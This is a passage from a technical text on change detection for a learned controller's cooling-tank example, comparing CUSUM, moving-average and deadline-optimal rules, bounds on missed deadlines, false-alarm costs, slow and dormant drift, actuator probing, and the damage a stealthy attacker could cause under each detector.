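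The conditional-score CUSUM of Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, is designed for systems with many state components, where probability densities are hard to calculate. A neural network learns the conditional score, which is the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to the next state y. From this gradient, the detector calculates the Hyvärinen score

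H_p(y, x) = ½ ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖² + ∇² log p(y | x)

where ∇² is the sum of the second derivatives over the components of y. CUSUM then adds up H_p − H_q, which is negative on average before the change and positive after it. For two bell curves with the same variance, this difference is proportional to the log-likelihood ratio, so in the tank the method is the same as ordinary CUSUM.

In a simulation with ten state components, the alarm came 16 steps after the change. But the method needs samples from both kernels to train its networks, so it suits only drifts that engineers can reproduce in advance, such as a known type of wear.

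The false alarm guarantee for this method also shows how dependence weakens such bounds. The detector caps each increment at ±M. Suppose that after l steps the pair of consecutive states has forgotten its starting point with probability at least λ, and let κ = 2(l + 1)M / λ. If the sum falls by δ per step on average under nominal dynamics, then for thresholds above κ

mean time to a false alarm ≥ 0.94 · e^(4δ(h − κ)/κ²)

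The longer past states keep affecting the system, the larger κ is and the weaker the guarantee from a given threshold. The bound is also very loose. In the tank, where errors are independent and M could be 3σ, κ is 18. Guaranteeing one false alarm a month would require a threshold of about 1,750, with a delay of about two and a half days, whereas Siegmund's formula gives a threshold of 8.8 and a delay of 17.9 minutes.

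Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh acknowledge that l and λ are hard to estimate, and in their experiments they set κ to 2.05M as a heuristic. But their definition makes κ at least 4M, because l is at least 1 and λ is at most 1, so their theorem does not guarantee the curve they plot as a lower bound. For correlated data, a usable threshold therefore has to come from long recordings or simulations of the nominal system that preserve the correlation.

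## Setting the threshold to meet a deadline

With a threshold of 5.8, CUSUM detects the tank's fouling after 12.0 minutes on average, exactly the alarm deadline, but it misses the deadline in nearly 40% of cases. Depending on the noise, an alarm may come after 6 minutes or after 25, and an early alarm in one case does not make up for a late one in another.

Many alarms can be late even when the mean delay is well below the deadline. Suppose one detector always takes 10 minutes to raise an alarm, while another takes 4 minutes in three runs out of four and 28 minutes in the rest. Both have a mean delay of 10 minutes, but the second misses any deadline between 10 and 28 minutes in a quarter of its runs.

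When a constraint bans certain states, only the share of alarms that meet the deadline counts, so an alarm after 3 minutes is no better than one after 11 if both meet it. Aircraft navigation already works this way. According to Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*, its performance standards specify a required time to alert and worst-case probabilities of a missed detection and of a false alarm during a given period. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Factorial Linear Dynamical Systems for Transient Signal Detection*, likewise count a short radio signal as missed if the detection delay exceeds a tolerable limit.

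### Detection within a window

Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, turn this into a criterion for choosing a detector. Let T be the time of the alarm and ν the last reading before the change. For the tank's 12-minute deadline, the aim is to maximise

min_ν P(T ≤ ν + 12 | change after ν, T > ν)

which is the probability of an alarm in time, for the least favourable change point. The condition T > ν means that no false alarm came before the change. The limit on false alarms is

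P(T ≤ ℓ + m | no change, T > ℓ) ≤ α for every ℓ

If the detector has not raised an alarm by minute ℓ, the chance of a false alarm in the next m minutes is at most α, for any ℓ. The length m can differ from the deadline. For example, an operator might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in any day, so α would be 0.05 and m would be 1,440 minutes.

Fouling of different sizes has different deadlines, so the criterion uses a weighted average of the detection probability over several window lengths. Using the worst case over all lengths would not work, because the shortest window would always determine the result. In the tank, a detector designed for the 2-minute deadline of a 2σ loss would use little of the evidence for smaller losses.

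### Why a long mean time to a false alarm is not enough

Lorden's criterion requires the mean time to a false alarm to be at least a chosen value. Sokolov and colleagues show with a counterexample that this does not limit the probability of a false alarm in a particular window. Their detector never raises an alarm in its first month and afterwards raises one with probability 0.9 every minute. Its mean time to a false alarm is more than a month, but a false alarm is practically certain in the first 12 minutes of the second month. The quiet period could be longer and the probability closer to 1, so even a very long mean time does not guarantee that the probability of a false alarm stays below any given limit under 1 in every window.

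A heat-exchanger model that is accurate at the usual valve settings but poor at a rare one could unintentionally have a similar effect, with weeks without an alarm followed by several false alarms in an hour.

A limit on every window does guarantee a long mean. If the chance of a false alarm in any m minutes is at most α, then the chance of getting through k windows in a row without one is at least (1 − α)ᵏ. The mean time to a false alarm is the sum, over all minutes, of the probability that no alarm has come yet. Adding up these probabilities window by window gives

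mean time to a false alarm ≥ 1 + m(1 − α)/α

If the chance of a false alarm in any 1,440 minutes is at most 5%, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1 + 1,440 × 19 = 27,361 minutes, or about 19 days.

For many detectors engineers can also convert in the other direction. If the chance of a false alarm is the same every minute, a detector with mean time γ has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/γ)^m

of raising one in any m minutes. When m is much smaller than γ, this is about m/γ. Sokolov and colleagues compared the formula with more direct calculations for CUSUM and several window-based rules, and the two differed by at most 12% of the probability itself. The agreement is for independent readings. For residuals that vary with the valve setting, engineers would have to measure the false alarm rate separately at each setting.

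### Alarm rules that forget old evidence

CUSUM can start its sum at any past reading. If engineers care only about changes that began within the last M readings, they can restrict the starting points to those readings, which gives window-limited CUSUM. The finite moving average goes further and always adds up exactly the last M readings. In the tank it raises an alarm when

xₙ₋₁₁ + xₙ₋₁₀ + … + xₙ ≥ c

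Sokolov and colleagues derive all of these rules from the principle of choosing the change that best explains the data. This gives CUSUM when nothing is known about how long the change lasts, window-limited CUSUM when only an upper limit is known, and the moving average when the exact length is known. They also propose a modified moving average that can raise an alarm before it has M readings, with thresholds adjusted for the shorter sums.

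Their simulations use the same shift as the tank example, one standard deviation in independent bell-curve noise. In one set, the alarm had to come within a window of 7 to 15 readings, with each length equally likely. They chose each threshold to give nearly the same chance of a false alarm in any 15 readings. The table gives the average probability of detecting the shift within the window.

| Chance of a false alarm in 15 readings | CUSUM | Window-limited CUSUM | Moving average | Modified moving average |
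|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 85% | 85% | 87% |
| 5% | 78% | 78% | 77% | 79% |
| 1% | 57% | 58% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 14% | 16% | 12% | 13% |

Lowering the false alarm limit from 10% to 0.01% cut the share of changes detected in time from about 86% to about 14%, while the choice of detection rule changed it by a few percentage points. The rules differed a little more with shorter windows of 5 to 10 readings. At a 1% chance of a false alarm in 10 readings, the modified moving average detected 42% of changes in time and CUSUM detected 37%.

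The moving averages in these simulations used only the shortest window, which is 7 readings in the table. They did best when the change was short, but the CUSUM rules did better when it was longer. A moving average is better suited to a single known deadline, because its window can match the deadline.

A moving average also comes with a simple guarantee. Sokolov and colleagues prove that its chance of a false alarm in any m readings is at most

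1 − P(sum of M clean residuals < c)^m

A threshold c of 13.8σ on the sum of 12 residuals guarantees at most a 5% chance of a false alarm per day in the tank. With a fouled exchanger, the sum exceeds this threshold with probability 31%, so the detector meets at least 31% of its deadlines. The true false alarm rate is lower than the guaranteed one, because successive sums share 11 of their 12 residuals and tend to exceed the threshold together. Engineers who can simulate the clean tank reliably could therefore lower the threshold somewhat.

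Tartakovsky and colleagues point out another practical advantage of the moving average. Its formula does not depend on the size of the shift, which is usually unknown, while CUSUM needs an assumed shift size to set its slack.

### What is known about the best rule

Finding the best rule for a fixed window is hard. In 2021, Tartakovsky and colleagues described the problem as open for every window longer than one reading. They solved a version in which the window has a random length and is equally likely to end after each reading. The best rule is then CUSUM with a small extra penalty. If the window closes with probability ρ at each reading, the sum becomes

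Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁) + ℓ(xₙ) + log(1 − ρ)

For a mean window of 12 minutes, ρ is 1/12 and the penalty is 0.087 per minute, so the tank's slack rises from 0.5σ to about 0.59σ. The penalty gives old evidence less weight because a change that began long ago has probably passed its deadline.

This rule beat a moving average in simulations with windows of random length. With a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and a mean window of 10 readings, it detected 35% of changes in time, compared with 31% for the moving average. The moving average did better when the window had a fixed length, as it does with a deadline.

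Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, solve a version with a fixed window of ξ readings. Let Lₙ be the likelihood ratio q/p of reading n. Their detector calculates

Wₙ = Lₙ + LₙLₙ₋₁ + … + LₙLₙ₋₁⋯Lₙ₋ξ₊₁

Each term is the evidence that the change started at a particular time within the last ξ readings. An alarm now would be in time for any of these starts, so the rule adds up their evidence. It leaves out earlier starts, for which an alarm would already be late. The sum is a truncated form of the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic.

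The probability of detection in time, averaged over the possible change points, turns out to have a simple form:

average detection probability = E[W at the alarm] / E[time to the alarm]

Both expectations are under nominal dynamics. The average weights each change point in proportion to the chance that the detector is still running at that time. This describes a setting where an operator restarts the detector after every false alarm and the drift begins at a random time. The best rule waits for a high W, but not so long that the growing denominator outweighs the gain from a higher W.

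The best threshold for W depends on the last ξ − 1 likelihood ratios. Strong evidence in the latest reading raises W now, but it also makes a high W more likely at the next reading, which makes waiting more valuable. Tajer and Heydari prove that the resulting rule is exactly optimal for the average, among all detectors with at least a given mean time to a false alarm.

They compared each rule's lowest detection probability over several change points, for a window of two readings and a shift of one standard deviation. When a false alarm took about 100 readings on average, their rule reached 19%, a threshold on single readings 18%, CUSUM 10% and ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts 2%. When it took about 20, their rule, the single-reading threshold and CUSUM were all between 43% and 46%. Rules that accumulate evidence over a long time lose the most detection probability when the window is very short and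 false alarms have to be rare.

The exact rule would be impractical for the tank because its threshold depends on the last 11 likelihood ratios. Even a coarse table with 10 values for each ratio would need 100 billion entries. Tajer and Heydari consider exact calculation practical for windows of two or perhaps three readings. A constant threshold is much simpler and detects almost as many changes in time. In a test with a window of three readings and an average of about 100 readings before a false alarm, it detected 69% of changes in time, compared with 73% for the exact rule.

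The guarantee for the least favourable change point is weaker. Tajer and Heydari prove that a constant threshold is close to optimal in this sense when false alarms are very rare and the window is longer than

log γ / KL(q‖p)

This is Lorden's limit on the delay. For the tank, it is 13.7 minutes at one false alarm per 940 minutes and 21.3 minutes at one per month. Both are longer than the 12-minute deadline, so the theorem doesn't apply.

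### A limit for every detector in the tank

We can find a limit on how much any rule could improve on these by giving the detector an easier task. In this task, the fouling either starts now or does not start at all, and the detector has all 12 readings before it must decide which. No real detector has this information, so none can do better.

If the exchanger is clean, the sum of the 12 residuals has mean 0. If it is fouled, the mean is 12σ. The standard deviation is √12 σ in both cases, so the means are

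12σ / (√12 σ) = √12 ≈ 3.46

standard deviations apart. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, comparing this sum to a threshold is the best possible decision rule. If the threshold lies z_F standard deviations above the clean mean and z_M below the fouled mean, then z_F + z_M = 3.46. Here z_F sets the probability of a false alarm in the window and z_M the probability of a miss. Every real detector therefore satisfies

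z_F + z_M ≤ 3.46

At one false alarm per 940 minutes, the chance of a false alarm in a 12-minute window is about 12/940, or 1.3%, which corresponds to z_F = 2.24. That leaves at most 1.23 for z_M, so the detector misses at least 11% of its deadlines. At one false alarm a month, z_F is 3.45. That leaves almost nothing for z_M, so the detector misses at least about half of its deadlines.

Dividing by the mean time to a false alarm is an approximation that assumes false alarms are about equally likely in every window. A detector could raise most of its false alarms in a few windows and detect fouling better there, but it would lose more in the other windows than it gained. The limit also assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the detector has no information besides the heat meter's readings.

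The next table compares this limit with a CUSUM that starts from a sum of zero and with a 12-minute moving average. The figures for these two detectors are approximations that treat the sums as continuous random walks, and may be off by two or three percentage points.

| Mean time to a false alarm | Chance in 12 minutes | Missed by CUSUM | Missed by moving average | Limit for any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
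| 340 min | 3.5% | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| 940 min | 1.3% | 28% | 19% | 11% |
| 2,180 min | 0.55% | 39% | 29% | 18% |
| 42,600 min | 0.03% | 76% | 63% | 49% |

CUSUM has the shortest worst-case mean delay of any detector on this meter, but the moving average meets more deadlines. Much of CUSUM's advantage in mean delay comes from raising some alarms very early and from limiting very long delays. Neither helps it meet more deadlines, because a very early alarm counts the same as one just before the deadline, and a very long delay is still a miss after it is shortened.

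In the earlier example of a 1% limit on violations, the detector could miss at most 0.4% of its deadlines. For the tank, that requires z_M = 2.65 and leaves 0.81 for z_F. Even a perfect rule would then raise a false alarm about every 50 minutes.

### Changing the tank instead of the rule

Because the limit holds for every rule, engineers who cannot accept it have to change something else. At one false alarm a month, the alternatives compare as follows:

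| Change | Limit on missed deadlines |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Fallback takes 4 minutes instead of 8 | 26% |
| Two independent readings a minute | 7% |
| Tank runs 2 °C below its limit instead of 1 °C | 0.7% |
| Meter has half the noise | 0.03% |

A faster fallback extends the deadline to 16 minutes, which raises the separation from 3.46 to 4. Taking two readings a minute instead raises it to √24, or 4.9, but only if the errors are independent. If the meter's error changes slowly, a second reading 30 seconds later mostly repeats the first.

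Running the tank cooler extends the deadline to 32 minutes, and all of the added time goes to collecting readings. But the tank then has to run cooler all year, even when nothing is wrong.

Halving the noise doubles the separation to 6.93. Extending the deadline increases the separation only with the square root of the number of readings, so the old meter would need 48 minutes to reach the same value. When the deadline is short, a better sensor therefore usually helps more than a longer wait, but it makes little difference if most of the residual comes from model error.

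The remaining choice is to accept more false alarms, and how many depends on what they cost.

### Pricing a false alarm against a missed deadline

Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, choose thresholds by cost. Their detector looks for attacks on systems such as water networks. Staff have to investigate every alarm, at a cost C each time it is false. With a threshold η, the loss over T time steps is

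C · FP(η) · T + D(k) + D(k + 1) + … + D(k + δ(η))

Here FP(η) is the false alarm rate, δ(η) is the expected delay, D is the damage per step, and k is the time when the attack starts. An attacker would choose the k that maximizes damage. Drift isn't timed to do damage, but assuming the worst k gives a cautious estimate for drift too.

In the water-network example, damage is proportional to hourly demand. At a false alarm cost of 7, the best fixed threshold gave a delay of 5 hours and a total loss of 171, of which 91 came from the attack. Raising the cost to 8 increased the best delay to 6 hours.

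This loss grows with every hour of delay, which suits gradual damage. For a ban, engineers can replace the damage term with the cost of a violation multiplied by the chance of missing the deadline:

yearly cost = false alarms per year · C + drifts per year · P(missed deadline) · V

where V is the cost of a missed deadline. This counts every missed deadline as a violation, which is nearly right for the tank with constant fouling.

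Suppose that the exchanger fouls once a year and that a false alarm costs one unit. With the 12-minute moving average, the yearly costs are:

| Mean time to a false alarm | False alarms per year | Yearly cost if V = 1,000 | Yearly cost if V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 min | 1,550 | 1,650 | 2,550 |
| 940 min | 560 | 750 | 2,460 |
| 2,180 min | 240 | 530 | 3,140 |
| 42,600 min | 12 | 640 | 6,310 |

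If a missed deadline is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best of these settings is one false alarm every day and a half. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the best is one every 16 hours, although one every 6 hours is almost as good. One false alarm a month, which most operators would probably prefer, is not the best setting in either case.

The calculation also gives the value of a better meter. With half the noise and one false alarm a month, the moving average misses roughly 0.1% of its deadlines, and the yearly cost at V = 1,000 falls from 530 to about 14. The better meter is therefore worth as much to the operator as avoiding about 500 false alarms a year.

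The result depends on how often drift occurs, which operators may know only roughly. If the exchanger fouled once in ten years, the second term would shrink to a tenth of its size, and one false alarm a month would give the lowest total at V = 1,000.

A threshold can also change with the system's state. Ghafouri and colleagues let theirs vary over the day, with a penalty of 10 for each change. The detection delay was 23 hours in the morning and one hour around the midday peak in demand. With a false alarm penalty of 8, varying the threshold reduced the total loss from 182 to 139. When the penalty for each change was 45 or more, a fixed threshold was best.

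For the tank, the equivalent is to raise the threshold when the liquid is well below its limit, where the deadline is longer, and lower it when the liquid is close to the limit. The operator then accepts frequent false alarms only when time is short. But the thermometer shows whole degrees, so the tank would need a finer one before the detector could vary the threshold this way.

### What frequent false alarms do to the response

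At one false alarm per 940 minutes and one fouling a year, there are about 560 false alarms for each real one. An operator who knows this has good reason to check each alarm before starting the fallback, but checking uses up part of the 12 minutes. If it takes 3 minutes, the detector has only 9 readings, and the lowest possible share of missed deadlines rises from 11% to 26%. Engineers therefore have to add any human check to the reaction time before they set the threshold, or let the alarm start the fallback automatically.

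False alarms do more harm when they trigger an automatic fallback. If the fallback runs for an hour after every alarm, one false alarm per 940 minutes of normal operation puts the tank on its cruder controller for 6% of the time. Meeting the 0.4% target would mean one false alarm every 50 minutes. The tank would then spend more than half its time on the cruder controller, and the learned policy would hardly be worth having.

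Each unnecessary switch can also cause harm. If the fallback has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating the constraint whenever it takes over a healthy tank, 560 false alarms a year create about a 5% risk of a violation. The cost C has to include this risk, because otherwise the calculation would favour a detector so sensitive that it causes more violations than it prevents.

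## Drifts that raise no alarm in time

The limits on missed deadlines for the cooling tank all assume that the drift is a sudden loss of σ of heat per minute. Real fouling can be weaker, stronger or slower, and some changes never affect the heat meter at all. Even a detector with a carefully chosen threshold can miss these changes.

### Losses that are too small or too large

If fouling removes s times σ of heat per minute, the tank reaches its limit after 20/s minutes, and the fallback needs 8 of them. The detector then has 20/s − 8 readings, each shifted by s standard deviations. Their sum separates a fouled exchanger from a clean one by

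s · √(20/s − 8) = √(20s − 8s²)

standard deviations. A small loss leaves time for many readings but barely shifts them, while a large loss shifts them a lot but leaves time for only a few. The separation is greatest, at 3.54, for a loss of 1.25σ.

The same calculation as for a loss of σ gives the lowest share of missed deadlines that any detector could achieve:

| Heat not removed, per minute | Alarm deadline | Separation | Missed, with a 1% chance of a false alarm before the deadline | Missed, with one false alarm per 940 min |
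|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 72 min | 2.12 | 58% | 24% |
| 0.5σ | 32 min | 2.83 | 31% | 16% |
| σ | 12 min | 3.46 | 13% | 11% |
| 2σ | 2 min | 2.83 | 31% | 51% |
| 2.5σ | 0 min | 0 | all | all |

Allowing a 1% chance of a false alarm in 72 minutes is much stricter than allowing a 1% chance in 2 minutes, so the last column keeps the rate of false alarms constant instead. At one false alarm a month, the first four limits are 79%, 64%, 49% and 86%. In every case, a loss of 0.25σ is harder to catch in time than a loss of σ.

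A real detector with a single setting does worse. The CUSUM with a slack of 0.5σ and a threshold of 5 takes about 142 minutes on average to detect a loss of 0.25σ, but the tank reaches its limit after 80 minutes.

A drift too small to detect can still violate the constraint unless the system settles at a new level before it reaches the limit. The tank in the example never settles, because the extra heat accumulates every minute. Suppose that a warmer tank gives off more heat to the room, so that its temperature levels off with a time constant of 60 minutes. The temperature then rises by at most 60 times the initial warming per minute. A loss of 0.25σ would warm the tank by at most 0.75 °C, which is within the limit, but a loss of 0.5σ would take it past the limit after 66 minutes.

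Tests with only large faults are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works. With losses of 4σ, nearly every alarm comes within a minute or two, but the fallback is too slow for a loss that large even then. These quick alarms also don't show that the detector can catch a loss of 0.25σ in time.

### Slow drift below CUSUM's slack

Suppose the loss starts at zero and grows by 0.005σ every minute. After 89 minutes, the missing heat has warmed the tank by 1 °C, but the loss is still only 0.45σ per minute. CUSUM subtracts 0.5σ from every residual, so its sum still tends to fall while the tank is violating its constraint. Noise can carry the sum over the threshold, and does so more often than with a clean exchanger, but whether this happens in time depends largely on chance. The same is true of any loss that grows by less than 0.00625σ per minute.

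A smaller slack helps only a little. With a slack of 0.25σ, the sum starts to climb after 50 minutes. By minute 81, the latest the fallback can start, the drift has added only about 2.4σ to the sum, while the threshold that keeps false alarms at one per 940 minutes is about 8.5σ. Even a detector designed for this exact ramp and given its starting time would have a separation of only 2.1 at minute 81, the same as for a constant loss of 0.25σ. Running a second CUSUM with a small slack beside the first is still worthwhile, but a tank that has to withstand this drift needs more margin or a better meter.

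The slack also has a lower limit. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, study a CUSUM that adds up D², the squared residual in units of its noise. Under nominal dynamics, D² averages m, the number of measured components. They prove that any slack above m keeps the sum from growing without limit when nothing is wrong. A slack just above m makes the detector sensitive to small faults but also to small errors in the noise model, while too large a slack can hide faults.

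For the tank, m is 1, and a loss of s times σ raises the average of D² to 1 + s². With a slack of 1.5, the sum tends to rise only when the loss exceeds 0.7σ. Squaring shrinks small shifts further, so slow drift is another reason to keep the sign of the residual.

### Models that learn the drift

Many controllers keep updating their dynamics model while they run. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) describes a controller whose model assigns a probability to each new observation. The surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability. After every step, the controller adjusts the model to make the latest observation more likely. It also widens its safety margins in proportion to the surprise.

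Nuchkrua and Boonto simulate abrupt changes, which produce a large surprise at once. If the dynamics drifted slowly instead, each update could absorb a little of the drift and keep the surprise near its normal level. Neither the margin nor an alarm based on surprise would then react.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the tank's model corrects its heat prediction every minute by a fraction η of the latest residual. If the loss grows by r per minute, the residual rises until each correction cancels a minute's growth, so its average settles at

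r / η

With η = 0.05 and r = 0.005σ, the average residual never exceeds 0.1σ, however fouled the exchanger becomes, so a detector that misses the start of the fouling is unlikely to catch it later. After a sudden loss of σ, the average residual falls to 0.5σ within 14 minutes and to 0.1σ within 45.

The remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the dynamics model from when engineers verified the policy. The controller can use the updated model, but the alarm should use residuals from the frozen one. Engineers can also estimate how far the dynamics have moved since verification by giving both models the same state and action and comparing their predictions. This comparison averages out much of the meter's noise.

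With a frozen model, however, every lasting change registers as drift. Warmer coolant in summer, a recalibrated meter and a new pump all bias its residuals, and a bias of 0.3σ was enough to raise the false alarm rate from one a month to one every 10 hours. Engineers can include a known influence such as coolant temperature as an input, but then they need nominal data from every season.

Other changes eventually require a new reference model. Before engineers replace the old one, they have to verify the policy again under the current dynamics. Otherwise, they are just accepting the drift as normal. Small losses can also add up to a large one. After ten replacements that each accept a loss of 0.1σ, the exchanger is 1σ worse than when engineers first verified it, so it makes sense to keep the original model for comparison.

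### Feedback that uses up the control reserve

The tank's policy did not react to the fouling because its thermometer showed only whole degrees. With a finer thermometer, the policy would open the coolant valve a little further whenever the tank began to warm, and the temperature would stay constant. This would protect the tank for a while but hide the fouling from anyone who monitored only the temperature.

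Suppose the heat removed is proportional to the valve opening times the exchanger's remaining effectiveness g, and a clean exchanger needs the valve half open. A fouled exchanger then needs an opening of 0.5/g to remove the same heat. The last column shows how much more heat the exchanger could remove with the valve fully open, as a share of the heat the tank receives.

| Remaining effectiveness | Valve opening | Reserve at full opening |
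|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 63% | 60% |
| 60% | 83% | 20% |
| 55% | 91% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% |

The temperature starts to rise only after the exchanger has lost half its effectiveness. By then, a fallback that opens the same valve can no longer cool the tank. The fallback becomes unreliable much earlier, because when the exchanger is at 55% effectiveness, opening the valve cools the tank at only a tenth of the nominal rate.

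A better policy masks the drift for longer, as the Cartpole policy did, but a residual that accounts for the action still shows it. At 80% effectiveness, for example, the model predicts 25% more heat than the meter measures.

Where no sensor measures the effect of the action directly, engineers should monitor the control effort as well as the error. The warning sign is control effort above what the nominal model predicts for the current load, while the error stays small. The prediction has to account for load because the valve also opens further on a hot day.

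A simple limit on effort is also useful. A valve at opening v has a reserve of 1/v − 1, whether fouling or hot weather made it open wider, so an alarm at 80% leaves a reserve of 25% for the fallback. In a machine with several actuators, each one needs its own check, because a robot can shift work from a weak joint to its neighbours without changing the total effort much.

### Dormant drift

Monitoring control effort cannot detect a change in an actuator that the policy never uses. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change in the dynamics dormant if every sequence of states and actions has the same probability under the running policy as it did before the change. They show that data from normal operation contain no information about such a change.

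The argument starts from the probability of a sequence, given its first state:

π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Drift changes P for certain state-action pairs. If the policy never reaches any of those pairs, every factor in the product stays the same, and so does the probability of every sequence. No statistic computed from the data, such as prediction error or reward, can then distinguish drift from no drift. In Lorden's limit, the KL divergence is zero, so the detection delay is infinite.

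Nguyen and Huynh's main example is an actuator that carries out only a fraction g of each command. If the policy always commands zero, the actuator does nothing, whatever the value of g.

Dormant drift is harmless while the policy stays the same, because it leaves the distribution of state sequences, and therefore the probability of a violation, unchanged. It becomes dangerous when the behaviour changes. Nguyen and Huynh consider a robot that receives a new task and now needs its weakened joint.

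For a safety monitor, the most important change of behaviour is the switch to the fallback. Fallbacks often rely on actions that a good policy avoids, such as full braking. Suppose the tank's fallback opens an emergency coolant valve that the learned policy never uses. If the valve has seized, the tank will overheat even if the detector raises its alarm well before the deadline.

Drift can also affect a part of the system that the policy rarely uses. If the policy uses that part in only 1% of minutes, and each use shifts the residual by σ, the average divergence per minute falls from 0.5 to 0.005. At one false alarm a month, Lorden's limit on detection delay rises from 21 minutes to about a day and a half.

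### Finding dormant drift by probing

The only way to detect dormant drift is to use the affected part. Nguyen and Huynh's method does this with short pulses, each of which moves one idle actuator for eight steps. A learned model predicts the response of a healthy actuator and the response of one that has kept only 35% of its effectiveness. Let h be the difference between these two predictions, and r the difference between the observed response and the healthy prediction. The score is

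S = (r · h) / ‖h‖

It measures how far the response has moved in the direction expected of a fault. Errors at right angles to h do not affect it.

The method sorts each score into one of five bins. Calibration runs show how often each bin occurs with a healthy and with a faulty actuator, and the method uses these frequencies in Bayes' rule to update the fault probabilities of all actuators. It then chooses the pulse with the largest expected reduction in risk per unit of cost, giving more weight to actuators that important future tasks need. It estimates fault size separately, using only pulses whose bin is more likely with a fault than without one, because ordinary noise could otherwise produce a confident estimate of a fault that does not exist.

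Nguyen and Huynh tested this on six simulated robots. In 80% of the trials, one idle actuator dropped to 35% effectiveness. They set the alarm so that a trial without a fault had about a 5% chance of triggering it. The table shows how often each approach detected the fault before the robot received its new task.

| Robot | Idle actuators | Random pulses | Chosen pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99% | 99.5% |
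| Hopper | 2 | 88% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5% | 75% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5% | 73.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5% | 16.5% |

Much of this pattern is due to the small number of pulses. The robots could run one pulse every five rounds, which allowed only three to seven pulses between the fault and the new task. That is too few to try each of the Humanoid's 16 idle actuators once. On the Humanoid, a simpler rule for choosing pulses did better, with 24%.

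In a separate test on the four robots with the most idle actuators, the detection rate rose from 20% with two pulses after the fault to 48% with four and 69% with six. A deadline therefore limits probing the same way it limits passive detection.

These results come from favourable conditions. Each pulse started from a saved simulator state, but a real plant must be tested from whatever state it is in. The method also assumes that at most one part has changed, and that engineers know in advance which parts could fail and what a failure would look like. Nguyen and Huynh report that mild faults, whose effect is close to the noise, remain hard to identify. They have not tested the method on hardware.

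### What a probe costs

A stronger pulse gives a clearer measurement but disturbs the system more. When Nguyen and Huynh increased the pulse size from 0.10 to 0.35 on three of the robots, the average error in estimated effectiveness fell from 0.26 to 0.18. Pulses larger than 0.25 hardly improved performance on the later tasks. They apply a fixed penalty of 0.01 to each probing step, which accounts for the interaction but not for the danger of a particular movement.

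How long a test of the tank's emergency valve must last depends on how far the valve opens. Suppose a working valve, fully open, shifts each heat-meter reading by 2σ compared with a seized one. A test that may miss 0.4% of seized valves and wrongly reject 1% of working ones needs a separation of about 5, which takes 7 readings. With the valve only a quarter open, the shift is 0.5σ and the test takes about 100 minutes, because halving the opening quadruples the length of the test. A test with the valve partly open can also miss a blockage that restricts only the full flow.

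How often to test depends on how dangerous a test is. Suppose that the valve seizes λ times a year, that a test every T years finds the fault, and that staff repair it immediately. On average, a seized valve then goes unnoticed for half the interval, so the valve is out of order for a share λT/2 of the time. If the tank needs its fallback f times a year, and each test has a probability p of causing a violation, the yearly risk is about

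f · λT/2 + p/T

which is lowest at T = √(2p / (fλ)).

If a valve seizes once in ten years and is tested once a year, it is out of order 5% of the time, ten times the 0.5% failure rate assumed for the fallback in the earlier example. If the tank fouls once a year and one test in 100,000 causes a violation, the best interval between tests is about 5 days and the yearly risk of a violation is 0.14%. If one test in 1,000 causes a violation, the best interval is about 7 weeks and the risk is 1.4%.

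The timing and direction of a test affect p. Opening an extra coolant valve moves the tank away from its temperature limit, so that test is safe with respect to the limit. Full braking is unsafe in dense traffic, so a car should test it on an empty road. One benefit of false alarms is that any that start the fallback also test it.

### The largest deviation without an alarm

Each drift discussed so far had an assumed size and course. People who protect industrial plants against tampering cannot make such assumptions, because an intruder may know the alarm threshold and stay below it. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that few real adversaries know a system completely, but that assuming they do gives a useful worst case for judging detectors.

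A stealthy adversary is by definition never detected, so detection rates are useless for comparing detectors against it. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed measuring the damage instead. For each threshold, they determine the largest deviation per unit of time that the adversary can cause without raising an alarm, and plot it against the mean time between false alarms. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but allows a larger deviation. The detector with the lower curve is better.

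Points on such a curve are easy to calculate for the tank. If CUSUM with a slack of 0.5σ and a threshold of h has raised no alarm, the residuals of any n successive minutes add up to less than h + 0.5n, in units of σ, because a larger total would have pushed the sum past h. A threshold c on single residuals allows a total of up to cn. Each σ of missing heat warms the tank by 0.05 °C. Ignoring the meter's noise for the moment, the tank can warm by this much in 12 minutes without an alarm:

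| Mean time to a false alarm | Threshold on single residuals | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 340 min | 1.65 °C | 0.50 °C |
| 940 min | 1.84 °C | 0.55 °C |
| 2,180 min | 1.99 °C | 0.59 °C |
| 42,600 min | 2.44 °C | 0.74 °C |

The tank starts 1 °C below its limit, so the threshold on single residuals allows a violation in every row. CUSUM does not, because its sum includes earlier readings.

Noise loosens the bound, but over 12 minutes the meter's errors mask more than 0.40 °C of warming in only 1% of cases. With a CUSUM threshold of 5, the tank therefore has at most a 1% chance of warming by more than 0.95 °C in a given 12 minutes without an alarm, whatever course the drift takes.

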